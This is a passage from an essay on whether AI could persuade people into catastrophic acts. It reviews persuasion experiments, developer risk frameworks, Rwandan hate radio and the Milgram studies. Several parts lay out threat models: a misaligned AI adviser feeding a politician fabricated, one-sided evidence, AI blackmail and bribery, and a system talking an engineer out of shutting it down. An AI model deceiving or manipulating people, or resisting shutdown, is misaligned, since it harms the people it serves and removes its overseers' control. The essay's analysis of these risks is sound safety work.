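These categories overlap. If the week's calculations were real but worthless, a system that mentioned only the waste would mislead the engineer without lying. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) says there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion, partly because facts can be used selectively. Persuasion can also be unintentional under the definition in Burtell and Woodside's *Artificial Influence* (2023), which describes AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. One of their examples is Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google asked in 2022 to check whether its conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language. He became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, though Google had never meant it to make anyone believe that.

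A system that can only communicate still has most of these methods. It can blackmail someone if it knows a secret and has somebody to tell it to. It needs money to pay someone, but it can promise payment with words alone, which is deception if it knows it cannot pay. Some of the disagreement over "superhuman persuasion" is therefore about what the term covers. Sceptics tend to picture a conversation that leaves the listener sincerely convinced, while people who fear it often include lies, bribes and threats. A proof that argument and charm have a limit would not apply to blackmail.

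### A scale of persuasive power

A contributor to an internet forum has proposed a six-level scale of persuasive ability, from a persuader worse than most people to one that could make anybody do anything. The contributor developed the scale in a day, using reasoning rather than experiments, but it separates claims that people on both sides of the debate tend to lump together.

The lowest level of persuader is weaker than a friend or a reasonably good salesman, and could talk someone into a well-supported idea but not into a romantic weekend. The forum writer thinks AI has already reached this level, and that it is held back from going further because people know they are dealing with a machine. Early cinema audiences ducked when a train came towards them, but no improvement in film has sent people running for the exits. A man sends his mother flowers partly because she will be sad if he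 doesn't, but he can close a chatbot that nags him. The cinema comparison is only half convincing, since audiences still cry at films they know are invented. People also don't always know that they are dealing with a machine. Burtell and Woodside quote the chief executive of the company behind Xiaoice, a Chinese companion chatbot, as saying that users commonly suspect a real person is typing.

An ordinary human persuader is about as good as the best salesman at the local car dealership, or a relative who badly wants something. This level of persuasion is clearly possible, because people reach it. Hardly any of them spend more than one per cent of their time practising, while an AI system gets something like expert training in everything. However, much of what looks like human persuasion is exchange, and software has less to trade than an employer who can offer a salary or a stranger in a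 bar who can offer the prospect of romance.

A few charismatic leaders have given some people, in some places, goals they never had before, to the point where they devoted their lives to a cause. An AI system might do the same without much charm, by being the adviser people already consult about everything, or by running a company or a government better than any person could. It is unclear how much of these leaders' success came from skill. Many found followers who were already looking for a leader, and they had publicity, such as posters on every street corner, that a program confined to a chat window would lack.

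The next level applies the same ability to very many people individually, so that each hears whatever works best on them. This looks like a small step for a system that had reached the charismatic level, and holy books and manifestos have moved multitudes with hardly any tailoring. The forum writer has two doubts. The first is that the system would need access to all those people, which its owners could refuse. They could in principle, but companies do not seem inclined to, since Xiaoice alone had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. The second is that advertisers and churches already tailor their messages to different groups, and people may not differ enough for a persuader to gain much by going beyond a hundred or so types.

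Levels above this on the scale exceed known human ability. A hypnotic persuader could get people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seemed spooky or incomprehensible. Such a persuader might be possible because people sometimes act out of character without knowing why, and a system with enormous amounts of data might find principles behind this that humans have missed. But ordinary hypnosis needs a willing and suggestible subject, is not thought to make people harm themselves or others, and may be little more than playing along. Success in persuading people to do what they already want is poor evidence that they could be persuaded to do what they don't want.

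The top level is control of any behaviour, where the right noise makes a person pick up an axe. Every possible action corresponds to some state of the brain, so in principle an input might exist that produces that state. Scientists can trigger seizures in rats with light, but only by altering the rats' brain cells and shining the light directly on the brain, and a seizure is a breakdown, which is presumably far easier to cause than a purposeful act. Researchers who know a model's internal settings can find innocent-looking inputs that force a particular output. But a brain may be as hard to predict as the weather, and even if it isn't, a speaker sees very little of it. People who seem alike may differ inside, just as two computers can show identical screens while running different operating systems, and an attack that works on one will usually fail on the other.

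The forum writer would be surprised if an AI were more persuasive than a charismatic leader multiplied across many people, and very surprised if it could make people do whatever it wanted. This guess seems reasonable, but it still allows for persuasion well beyond what any human has managed.

### The case for a ceiling

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, stated the sceptical view in a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He was confident that the greatest intelligence in the universe could not "construct 10 words that will make me kill myself". Wiblin agreed, and the claim is hard to dispute. But this is about the hardest case for persuasion, because it sets a few words against one of the strongest motives a person has. Conrad Roy, in the *Carter* case, was already close to suicide and died after long contact with someone he trusted.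 *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions reported cases of suicide, fraud and conspiracy belief in connection with AI influence, and adds that researchers still understand the causal links poorly. These cases don't refute Caplan, but they suggest that his resistance to ten words is a poor guide to how months of conversation might affect someone else.

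The channel may also limit persuasion. A chess engine far better than any human will still lose to a mediocre player if it can use only half its pieces, and a superintelligence with only 500 words of text may be at a similar disadvantage. Intelligence cannot make up for every lack of information about the listener or of means to influence them. This argument is sound for short conversations with strangers, but it weakens as the conversation lengthens, because an assistant that someone uses every day learns more about them and has more chances to persuade them. The chess comparison also assumes an opponent who knows that a game is going on, while the engineer at midnight may think she is just being told about some calculations.

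People also learn to ignore a source whose messages only leave them worse off, however clever the messages are. Hugo Mercier (2017), a French cognitive scientist, makes a similar argument. He disputes the view that people readily accept unfounded claims, even when believing them is harmful, and that they do so mainly under the influence of authorities and demagogues. strategy+business' *The evolution of trust* reports his evolutionary reasoning. If humans believed whatever they heard, others would have exploited them until they were better off not listening at all, and communication would have collapsed. Since it didn't, people must have ways of screening out unreliable messages and punishing those who send them. His historical evidence includes failures of mass persuasion from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns, according to *Not Born Yesterday*, the University of New England's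 announcement of one of his lectures.

Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who takes the danger seriously, accepts much of this in her report *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). She expects there to be few easy ways to manipulate people, because humans evolved under pressure to resist manipulation as well as to practise it. The CIA's MKUltra programme looked for extreme methods of control without much success, although her impression is that the effort was not very careful. Only about 5 per cent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. When studies find that propaganda works, the effects are small, perhaps one or two percentage points of the vote. She notes that people's exposure was also small, often a few minutes of television a week.

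That last qualification also matters for Mercier's evidence. Campaigns and propaganda ministries mostly send one message to millions of people and cannot answer back when a listener objects. Their failures are good evidence about broadcasting but weaker evidence about a long private conversation. Habits of vigilance also evolved among humans, who have faces, reputations and friends in common, and it is unclear how well they would work on software that has none of these.

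### How a persuader might work below the ceiling

Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, a critical review of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday*, quotes his view that people's minds are changed by "long-established, carefully maintained trust, clearly demonstrated expertise, and sound arguments". Mercier means this as reassurance, because these things are hard to come by. But they could well be design goals for an AI assistant. The reviewer argues that Mercier underestimates how well self-interested manipulation and deception can work.

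*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) develops the point about expertise with the story of a politician whose AI adviser is nearly always right. He once dismissed its warnings about an infrastructure bill, and his state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs. Over a month, the system gives him reasons to believe that his oldest human adviser is working against him. A think-tank report seems to confirm it, as do emails from voters, though these trace back to the same system. When he asks for the evidence on the other side, the system gives him the weakest available. He could distrust the system in general, but then he would work more slowly than rivals who trusted theirs.

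This answers the argument about distrusted channels fairly directly. People can ignore a source that only harms them, but they can't easily ignore one that helps them ninety-nine times out of a hundred, and even someone ordinarily vigilant would have reason to believe it the hundredth time. The essay claims only that such a system could get most people to do something slightly crazy, not that it could convince anybody that 1 + 1 = 3. A second AI system might expose the lie, if doing so served its goals and it was in a position to. A good record on infrastructure bills also may not carry over to a monstrous request. The more out of character the advice, the more likely the politician is to ask someone else about it, so such an adviser would do better with a long series of small misleading steps than with one large one.

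Trust can also come from affection. Barnes describes AI companions, each built for one particular person, with which about half of users would form an emotional bond after some months. A companion would influence its user's opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner does, except that whoever controlled the companion could choose the opinions. Burtell and Woodside report signs of attachment to existing companions, but not of this influence. Xiaoice's makers found that its conversations averaged 23 turns a session, against nine for people texting each other, and users of Replika, another companion, were fairly quick to share intimate details of their lives. An opinionated partner does influence most people, but not many would help cause human extinction because a partner suggested it.

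Burtell and Woodside also list reasons why AI might persuade better than people do. It can draft many replies and send the one most likely to work. It does not get tired or lose patience with difficult people, and it can apply what it has learned from all its other conversations. But it has no body language or first-hand experience, and many people distrust new technology, particularly when it belongs to a company or government they dislike. It is also uncertain whether people conform to a machine in private as they do to a group of other people. In role-plays known as "AI box" experiments, one person plays a confined AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. These are weak evidence that text can be enough, because the players knew they were dealing with a human in a game.

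None of these routes has to work on everyone. Salespeople and cult leaders do well despite failing with most of the people they meet, because different people are open to different approaches and a persuader can move on. A system able to switch between the styles of many gifted persuaders might therefore reach more people than any one of them could. If that failed, it could rely on making many copies of itself. Wiblin, drawing on Holden Karnofsky, argued to Caplan that software can copy itself far faster than people can reproduce, so machines no cleverer than humans might overwhelm them by the quantity of their thought and action. Caplan replied that machines already outnumber him and that he does not worry about the ones people designed to serve them. His reply concerns the machines' motives and does not address what a hostile system could do with numbers.

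An appeal that works on one person in 100,000 will persuade a thousand people if it reaches 100 million. But they will be the thousand people most open to it, and they may have no access to anything dangerous. To win over a particular engineer or general, a persuader needs a stronger appeal, and reaching many people helps only by letting it influence those around the target.

### Would persuasion come first?

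In October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes" (reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*). He did not define superhuman persuasion or give an argument for his prediction. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, cite him among experts who think that merely letting such systems talk to people would pose grave risks, but he did not say that in the post.

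Barnes had already given a reason to expect AI systems to become persuasive early. Planning over months or years is hard to learn because results arrive slowly, whereas a conversation is over in minutes and a developer can then ask the listener what they think. She calculated that $100 million would buy about 30 million ten-minute conversations with people paid $20 an hour. Sceptics answer that nobody has a cheap way to measure real persuasion, since what people say just after a chat may not reflect what they believe or what they will do. Barnes grants this weakness but thinks follow-up surveys and records of how people use a product over time would partly make up for it.

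She also estimated the probability that different persuasive technologies would become possible at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, though she called her numbers "very made-up". She gave 30 per cent to the companion and 30 per cent to an assistant that people trust over their friends and allow to filter their news. She gave 15 per cent to a stronger persuader that could talk to people who had been warned it might lie and leave about half of them trusting it above other sources for the next few days. A few days could be enough, because it would only need to get them to talk to it again before the effect wore off. The estimates depend partly on timing, so even a technology that was certain to arrive would have a low probability if strategic planning arrived at about the same time.

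The order matters to the question of direct agency because a system that was very persuasive in a ten-minute conversation but could not plan beyond it would fail the control test, however many people it persuaded. Altman seems to have come to worry about persuasion with no plan behind it. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he was more concerned about AI persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover.

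## How persuasive AI systems have proved in experiments

Researchers have tested part of Altman's prediction by setting AI systems against skilled human persuaders in short typed conversations. The results are more impressive when the listeners had to give up more. They give up nothing by changing a number on a survey. Keeping the new opinion for months is harder, because it has to survive second thoughts and other people's arguments. A donation costs money, and someone who commits a dangerous or criminal act could lose their job, their freedom or their life. The evidence that AI can change survey answers is strong, but the evidence stops well short of dangerous or criminal acts, which matter most for premise 3.

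### AI against human experts

AI systems faced their toughest human opponents in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 listeners recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers registered their methods in advance, which makes it harder to search the data afterwards for a flattering result.

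In three of the experiments, each listener rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a typed conversation with a partner who argued for the proposal, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell listeners whether the partner was a person or an AI system. A typical conversation had six exchanges and took 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, so that the researchers could subtract any change from answering the same questions twice.

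Hackenburg and colleagues tested commercial AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI against three groups of skilled human persuaders. They held a three-week tournament in which 1,154 ordinary people had 9,475 conversations, and invited roughly the best tenth to face the AI. They also hired 56 competitive debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and included four former world champions. The debaters picked the issues, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research, with a top prize of £1,000. The third group was 19 professional canvassers, who had typically tried to persuade people in about 10,000 conversations over their careers.

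| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points beyond the control group | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points, enough to take someone from mild opposition to mild support. Each lead in the table has a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the persuasiveness of each human persuader in the first two experiments, and none scored above the AI average. If superhuman persuasion means beating the best available humans in a single conversation, these systems already have it, at least in text, with strangers, on policy questions.

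AI systems are still far from being able to reliably persuade any particular person. Among listeners who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. If a plan needed ten particular opponents to change sides, and each conversation had an independent 48 per cent chance of success, the plan would work about once in 1,500 attempts. Even that assumes people are as easy to persuade to go along with a dangerous request as to support a policy proposal.

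Coaching did not help the humans much. Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of practice with software that let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 50% more checkable claims, but their results improved by only one point, which could easily have been chance. In the same experiment, they trailed the AI by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it.

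Earlier studies are less consistent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and concluded that language models can match people at persuasion, but that their success depends strongly on the setup. The choice of model, the design of the conversation and the subject together accounted for about 82 per cent of the variation between studies, although none of them was statistically significant alone. That figure is at best suggestive, because a statistical model with several factors can fit only 12 results well by chance.

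The older studies that Hackenburg and colleagues review are consistent with this. They cite a 2023 meta-analysis in which early AI systems were no more persuasive than people on average, and a 2021 system that could not match professional debaters. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which AI shifted voters' preferences, and 2025 work with GPT-4 by Salvi and colleagues, as part of the evidence that AI could approach or surpass online crowd workers at persuasion. Most likely, early or badly instructed chatbots have no reliable advantage over people, while good ones with the right instructions do. The comparison with experts still rests on a single team's preprint and would be much stronger evidence if another team replicated it.

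### More claims, and less accurate ones

The AI systems' lead came mostly from how much they wrote. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to compose, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a version of the AI to about the debaters' message length and writing speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

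This result fits the argument that a narrow channel limits even a very clever persuader. Per word, the AI was no more persuasive than a well-prepared debating champion. It showed no sign of using a secret principle of human psychology, as the hypnotic persuader on the forum writer's scale would. The result might also mean that AI would lose much of its advantage on the telephone, since an artificial voice that spoke five times as fast as a person would be useless.

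Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasiveness depends on the number of claims a listener could in principle check, rather than on words as such. The unrestricted AI made about 37 of these claims in a conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. This is a correlation, and the researchers cannot say what explains it. Each claim might add a little to the effect, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a listener cares about, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

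Claims did not have to be true to persuade. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number, and how strongly listeners felt that a partner had lied or made things up was barely related to how many of its claims were false. This seems to count against Mercier's view that people are good at screening out unreliable messages. He could fairly reply that vigilance depends on checking what people say and remembering who turned out to be wrong, and that neither is easy in 14 minutes with a stranger. But a courier or a pharmacist who has to decide on the spot may not have much longer.

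In earlier and much larger experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared four things that might make a model more persuasive: its size, extra training aimed at persuasion, better instructions, and information about the listener. The experiments covered 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Extra training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 per cent and better instructions by as much as 27 per cent. These gains are relative, so the full benefit of the training would take a model from moving people by eight points to moving them by about twelve. The researchers expect further gains to come more from these two methods than from larger models or from tailoring messages to individuals.

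The finding on tailoring supports the forum writer's doubts about how much a persuader gains by tailoring its message to each listener. It is weaker evidence about an assistant that has read someone's messages for two years, because a short experiment can't give a model comparable knowledge of a person. The finding on size is less comforting. If persuasive ability comes largely from training and instructions, someone with a reason to do so could make a modest model much more persuasive, and limits that apply only to the very largest models would not cover it.

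The 2025 team also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A developer who rewards a model for changing minds, as a company selling something might, could therefore end up with one that misinforms people as a by-product, even if nobody asked for lies. In terms of the control test, such a system would be deceiving people without having anything that clearly counts as a plan to do so.

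### What lasted and what people paid for

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked their listeners to rate the policies again, and 2,782 did so, between five and ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect on this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, but it covers a much longer period than the one or two months of earlier studies, such as the 2024 work by Costello and colleagues, who used AI conversations to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs.

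A single short conversation therefore still had a small but detectable effect most of a year later. Recruiting a loyal follower would require a far stronger lasting effect, presumably through repeated conversations, but the researchers say they do not know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Some plans would not need the belief to last. For example, a guard might open a door because of something he believed for only ten minutes, and changing his mind months later would not undo the consequences.

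The fourth experiment compared how well humans and an AI could raise money for the charity Save the Children. The humans were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity over seven years. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. After a conversation of about ten minutes, each listener could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more on average.

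This is better evidence than a survey answer because people gave up real money. But the sacrifice was very easy, since they had only just received the pound, the charity is famous and respected, and nobody had to explain the decision to a spouse or an employer. When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, they detected no effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

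A system that is good at changing opinions may not be equally good at getting people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite their own earlier study of political acts such as signing petitions, which found that a conversation's effect on attitudes could be unrelated to its effect on behaviour. Conversations packed with information, which changed opinions most, did less to get people to act. The 13-point shift on policy questions is therefore little evidence of what the same systems could get people to do.

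### Where the measurements stop

None of these experiments tried to persuade anyone to do something dangerous, and it is hard to see how one could, since a researcher who talked a participant into hurting somebody would have caused the injury. Lesser harms are also hard to study, because the rules that protect participants change what researchers want to measure.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes fairly typical precautions for a study in which a language model tried to persuade people. A university ethics board approved the study. Participants consented, knew that the material might be contentious and could leave at any time. Afterwards, the researchers told them that they had been talking to a language model. A real manipulator would take none of these precautions, and they limit what such a study can show. Permission to leave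 removes pressure. The explanation afterwards is supposed to undo any false belief, so researchers cannot observe what a harmful false belief does to someone over the following year.

The same researchers also built a simulated person for a language model to try to persuade. A simulation can't be harmed, so in principle it could be given requests that no ethics board would allow researchers to make of humans. But to check that it responded as humans would, researchers would have to make the same requests of humans.

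In March 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, described a method for testing manipulation that goes a little further towards measuring behaviour. Researchers randomly assign participants to no AI, an AI explicitly instructed to steer them, or an AI without that instruction. They measure participants' attitudes before and after, then give them a chance to act, and finally explain what the study was about. Including an AI without explicit instructions is a good idea because it should show how often a model manipulates people when nobody has told it to. But because the researchers must explain the study afterwards, they cannot give participants a choice with serious consequences.

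The UK AI Security Institute does not let Hackenburg and colleagues share most of their transcripts, partly because the transcripts contain personal details and partly because conversations labelled by how well they persuaded people could help someone train a persuasive model. The team has published 24 examples, along with the measurements from the rest. The restriction seems sensible, but it means that critics cannot easily read most of the conversations to look for an explanation the team missed.

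Several features of the experiments probably make AI look more persuasive than it would be elsewhere. The listeners had signed up and were earning about £12 an hour, so they read long messages that most people would ignore. They heard only one side, with no friend or relative present to dispute it. The AI and human persuaders never competed for the same listener in the same conversation, although Hackenburg and colleagues present their work as a contest between them. The AI's lead was also smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 for those who knew less. An engineer in charge of a dangerous machine knows far more about it than most people know about any government policy.

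The human persuaders also worked under conditions that may not have suited them. They were strangers to their listeners and could not paste in prepared text. They also had to type, although many of them spoke for a living or had won competitions by speaking. The researchers acknowledge that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, and that an AI's advantage over a stranger might not hold against someone the listener already trusts.

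Other omissions could make the AI seem less persuasive than it is. Fourteen minutes is far less time than the months a companion or trusted adviser would have. The systems could not offer money or make threats, and their instructions were to provide information, not to exploit anyone's loneliness or fear. Reported cases of people coming to harm after long involvement with a chatbot suggest these factors matter, but such cases have no control group.

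Listeners had also not been told that they might be arguing with a machine. The forum writer thought that knowing this was what limited AI's persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. This counts against the forum writer's view, but a label on a policy message is a milder warning than learning that one's closest confidant is software.

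### How developers class the danger

Official bodies as well as researchers now warn about AI that can out-persuade experts. Hackenburg and colleagues list the International AI Safety Report 2026 among the works that describe such AI as potentially very disruptive. Developers agree that it poses a danger but disagree about whether the danger is among the most severe, and their positions have moved in opposite directions.

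OpenAI initially treated persuasion as a possible catastrophic risk. The first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, listed persuasion among the categories in which OpenAI promised to track how dangerous its models were becoming. The threshold for the highest level, Critical, was content persuasive enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interest. The experimental results are far below that threshold. The best systems failed to win over about half of their opponents on questions where agreeing would not have harmed them.

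Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, does not include persuasion in its three tracked categories or in a second list of areas that OpenAI said it would study because they might later qualify. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm. It planned to deal with persuasion through its published rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

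Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the new version, and that some critics singled out the removal of persuasion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that many of the problems need a response from society, but did not think this excused OpenAI from watching for a model that could meet its old Critical threshold. He gave OpenAI's reasoning to o3, one of the company's own models, whose response called it "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research area. Mowshowitz has the stronger argument, because the absence of severe harm so far is a reason to expect a low score but does not bear on whether to keep measuring the capability.

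In May 2026 OpenAI returned to the subject in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The older framework remains the foundation of its approach. The new one names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and weapons such as biological and nuclear ones. It sets out three tiers of danger for each of the others but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring how people use a model after release will often work better than testing it beforehand. That makes sense for a propaganda campaign, which leaves a trail of accounts and messages, but monitoring would do less to catch a single conversation with one important person.

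In August 2026, after its agents attacked another company during a test, OpenAI said it would revise the Preparedness Framework again. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) covers monitoring, security and alignment, but not persuasion.

In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities for which it sets a critical threshold, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). A representative told the news site that the company had developed new tests involving human participants. The threshold remains in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, to a degree that could reasonably be expected to cause additional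 harm on a severe scale. DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially.

Google DeepMind recommends protecting a model that reaches the threshold against theft as strictly as one that could help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks. It decided against stricter protection because harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. Sceptics similarly argue that people would have time to notice what is happening and refuse to go along with it. The experiments give some support to the claim about time, since most of a conversation's effect fades, but less to the claim about noticing, because listeners could hardly tell an accurate partner from an inaccurate one.

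DeepMind also classes manipulation as misuse, in which a person uses the model to manipulate others. In most of OpenAI's examples, such as influence operations and election interference, the direct agent would likely be a human too. DeepMind has a separate threshold for models that might undermine human control on their own initiative, but it defines this threshold by a model's awareness of its situation and its ability to get around basic oversight, and does not mention persuasion. A system that talked an engineer out of switching it off would fall under that threshold only if its testers counted persuading the overseer as getting around oversight.

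## From persuaded people to mass killing

The experiments on persuasion measure only its effects on opinions and small donations. Evidence on whether words can lead people to kill, and how many people they can lead to do so, comes from history, criminal cases and some psychology experiments from the 1960s. This evidence bears directly on premise 3, that people act by their own choice and too few of them would choose acts that end humanity.

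### Hate radio in Rwanda

The best measurement of how many people a broadcaster can persuade to kill comes from Rwanda. Between April and July 1994, extremists who had seized control of the government led a campaign to exterminate the Tutsi minority. Soldiers, militias and ordinary members of the Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 people. The radio station RTLM, whose founders later stood trial in the Media case, urged the killers on throughout.

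Comparing places with and without RTLM reception would be misleading, because the station's owners may have put their transmitters where they expected a willing audience. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, instead used differences in reception caused by Rwanda's hills. A ridge between a village and the transmitter weakens the signal, and the ridge's location should have nothing to do with how much the villagers hate their neighbours. He predicted reception in 1,065 villages from terrain maps and compared it with the number of people in each village whom local courts later prosecuted for violence. He compared villages only within the same district, and allowed for their altitude and their distance from the transmitter.

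Participation was 62 to 69 per cent higher in a village with full reception than in one with none, but few villages came close to full reception. He estimated that the station added about 51,000 participants nationwide, or 10 per cent of the total. He repeated the analysis for Radio Rwanda, the state broadcaster, which was much less extreme, and found that its reception made no detectable difference. The effect therefore seems to come from what RTLM broadcast and not simply from having a radio.

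Much of the effect was indirect. RTLM drew about 6,000 people into militia violence in villages that could hear it, and another 16,000 in villages whose neighbours could. A likely explanation is that the broadcasts won over a few local leaders, who then recruited others in person. On these figures, the station accounted for nearly 30 per cent of the people prosecuted for militia violence. Militias probably did most of the killing, so RTLM's share of the deaths may have been above 10 per cent, but the study counted participants, not victims.

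*Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, by the political scientist Scott Straus, reports a 2002 survey of 210 perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide, chosen at random from 15 prisons. When asked whether radio had led them to take part, about 85 per cent of those who answered said no, and nobody named it as the main reason. Most said that somebody had come to them in person, usually an official, a local notable or a group of violent men. The timing of the broadcasts is also evidence against radio's influence, because most of the surviving inflammatory ones date from mid-May or later, when most of the killing was over.

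Straus concludes that RTLM had a real but marginal effect. In and around the capital, the station named people and places that killers then attacked. The minority who said that radio had incited them had committed more violence and were more likely to have led it, although they may have tuned in because they were already extreme. *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019) later restated his case without softening the conclusion.

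His findings and the statistical estimate are closer than they first appear. Fifteen per cent of the prisoners blamed the radio, and Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is 10 per cent. In both studies, the station mainly influenced a violent minority, who recruited most of the others face to face.

*Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018) presents a stronger challenge. Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organisation, points out that reception where people lived did not determine whether they listened. Rwandans heard the radio in bars, markets and other people's houses, and may well have carried sets to hillside fields where the signal was better. One militia member used to spend his mornings on his shop roof with a radio to his ear, then climb down and tell his neighbours what he had heard. Danning also removed reception from Yanagizawa-Drott's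 statistical model and found that it predicted violence just as well in villages that had not been used to fit it.

Random errors in measuring who listened would normally make the radio's effect look smaller than it was, so the first objection is less damaging than it seems. The second objection is more worrying, but the radio could easily add little to a prediction about any one village even if it caused a tenth of the participation. Ten per cent is a reasonable estimate with a wide margin of error on both sides.

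RTLM also had the backing of a government and an army. It told listeners that the government would not punish them for killing Tutsis, that they could keep what they looted, and that the Tutsis were about to attack them. Anyone who refused to help counted as an accomplice of the enemy, and soldiers and militias killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the campaign. An AI system that could only talk would have to find a government or an army willing to back it in the same way. The effect of propaganda also depends on what listeners already believe. Danning cites research by Adena and colleagues, who found that Nazi radio led to more denunciations of Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism but backfired in places without one.

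The Rwandan genocide showed that ordinary people can be urged into killing their neighbours. It is much weaker evidence against premise 3 because the participants, like Hitler's followers, expected to survive, and many expected to end up richer.

### Obedience in the laboratory

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked volunteers at Yale to act as teachers in what he told them was a study of learning. Whenever a learner in another room gave a wrong answer, an experimenter told the volunteer to deliver a stronger electric shock. The learner was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. In the best-known version, about two-thirds of the volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts. This seems to undermine premise 3, because the experimenter only had to tell the volunteers to go on and did not have to convince them that hurting the learner was good.

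The two-thirds figure is not typical. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of the experiment with 740 participants and found that 43.6 per cent went to the maximum. The experimenter's distance from the volunteer was one of eight factors that made a difference. When he left the room and gave his instructions by telephone, only about a fifth obeyed fully, and some volunteers pretended to give stronger shocks than they did. The telephone version is the most relevant to an AI system, which also has to give its instructions from a distance. It is still not a close match, because the experimenter was a stranger to the volunteers, while a user may have confided in a chatbot for months.

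Later researchers have questioned whether the volunteers believed the shocks were real. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2019) revisits an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of 23 versions of the experiment, volunteers who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than those who had doubts. PsyPost (2019) describes an earlier study of 91 conversations that Milgram's team recorded right after the sessions. Most of the obedient volunteers said they had continued because they didn't think anyone was really being hurt.

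Participants who obeyed had a motive to say afterwards that they had doubted the shocks were real. Defenders of Milgram also reply that disbelief cannot easily explain how people behaved in the many replications, or what participants said about their own experiences. But if Perry and colleagues are even partly right, volunteers were more likely to refuse when they believed they were causing harm, as the sceptic would hope. That changes the lesson for premise 3, because a persuader can convince people that they are doing no harm.

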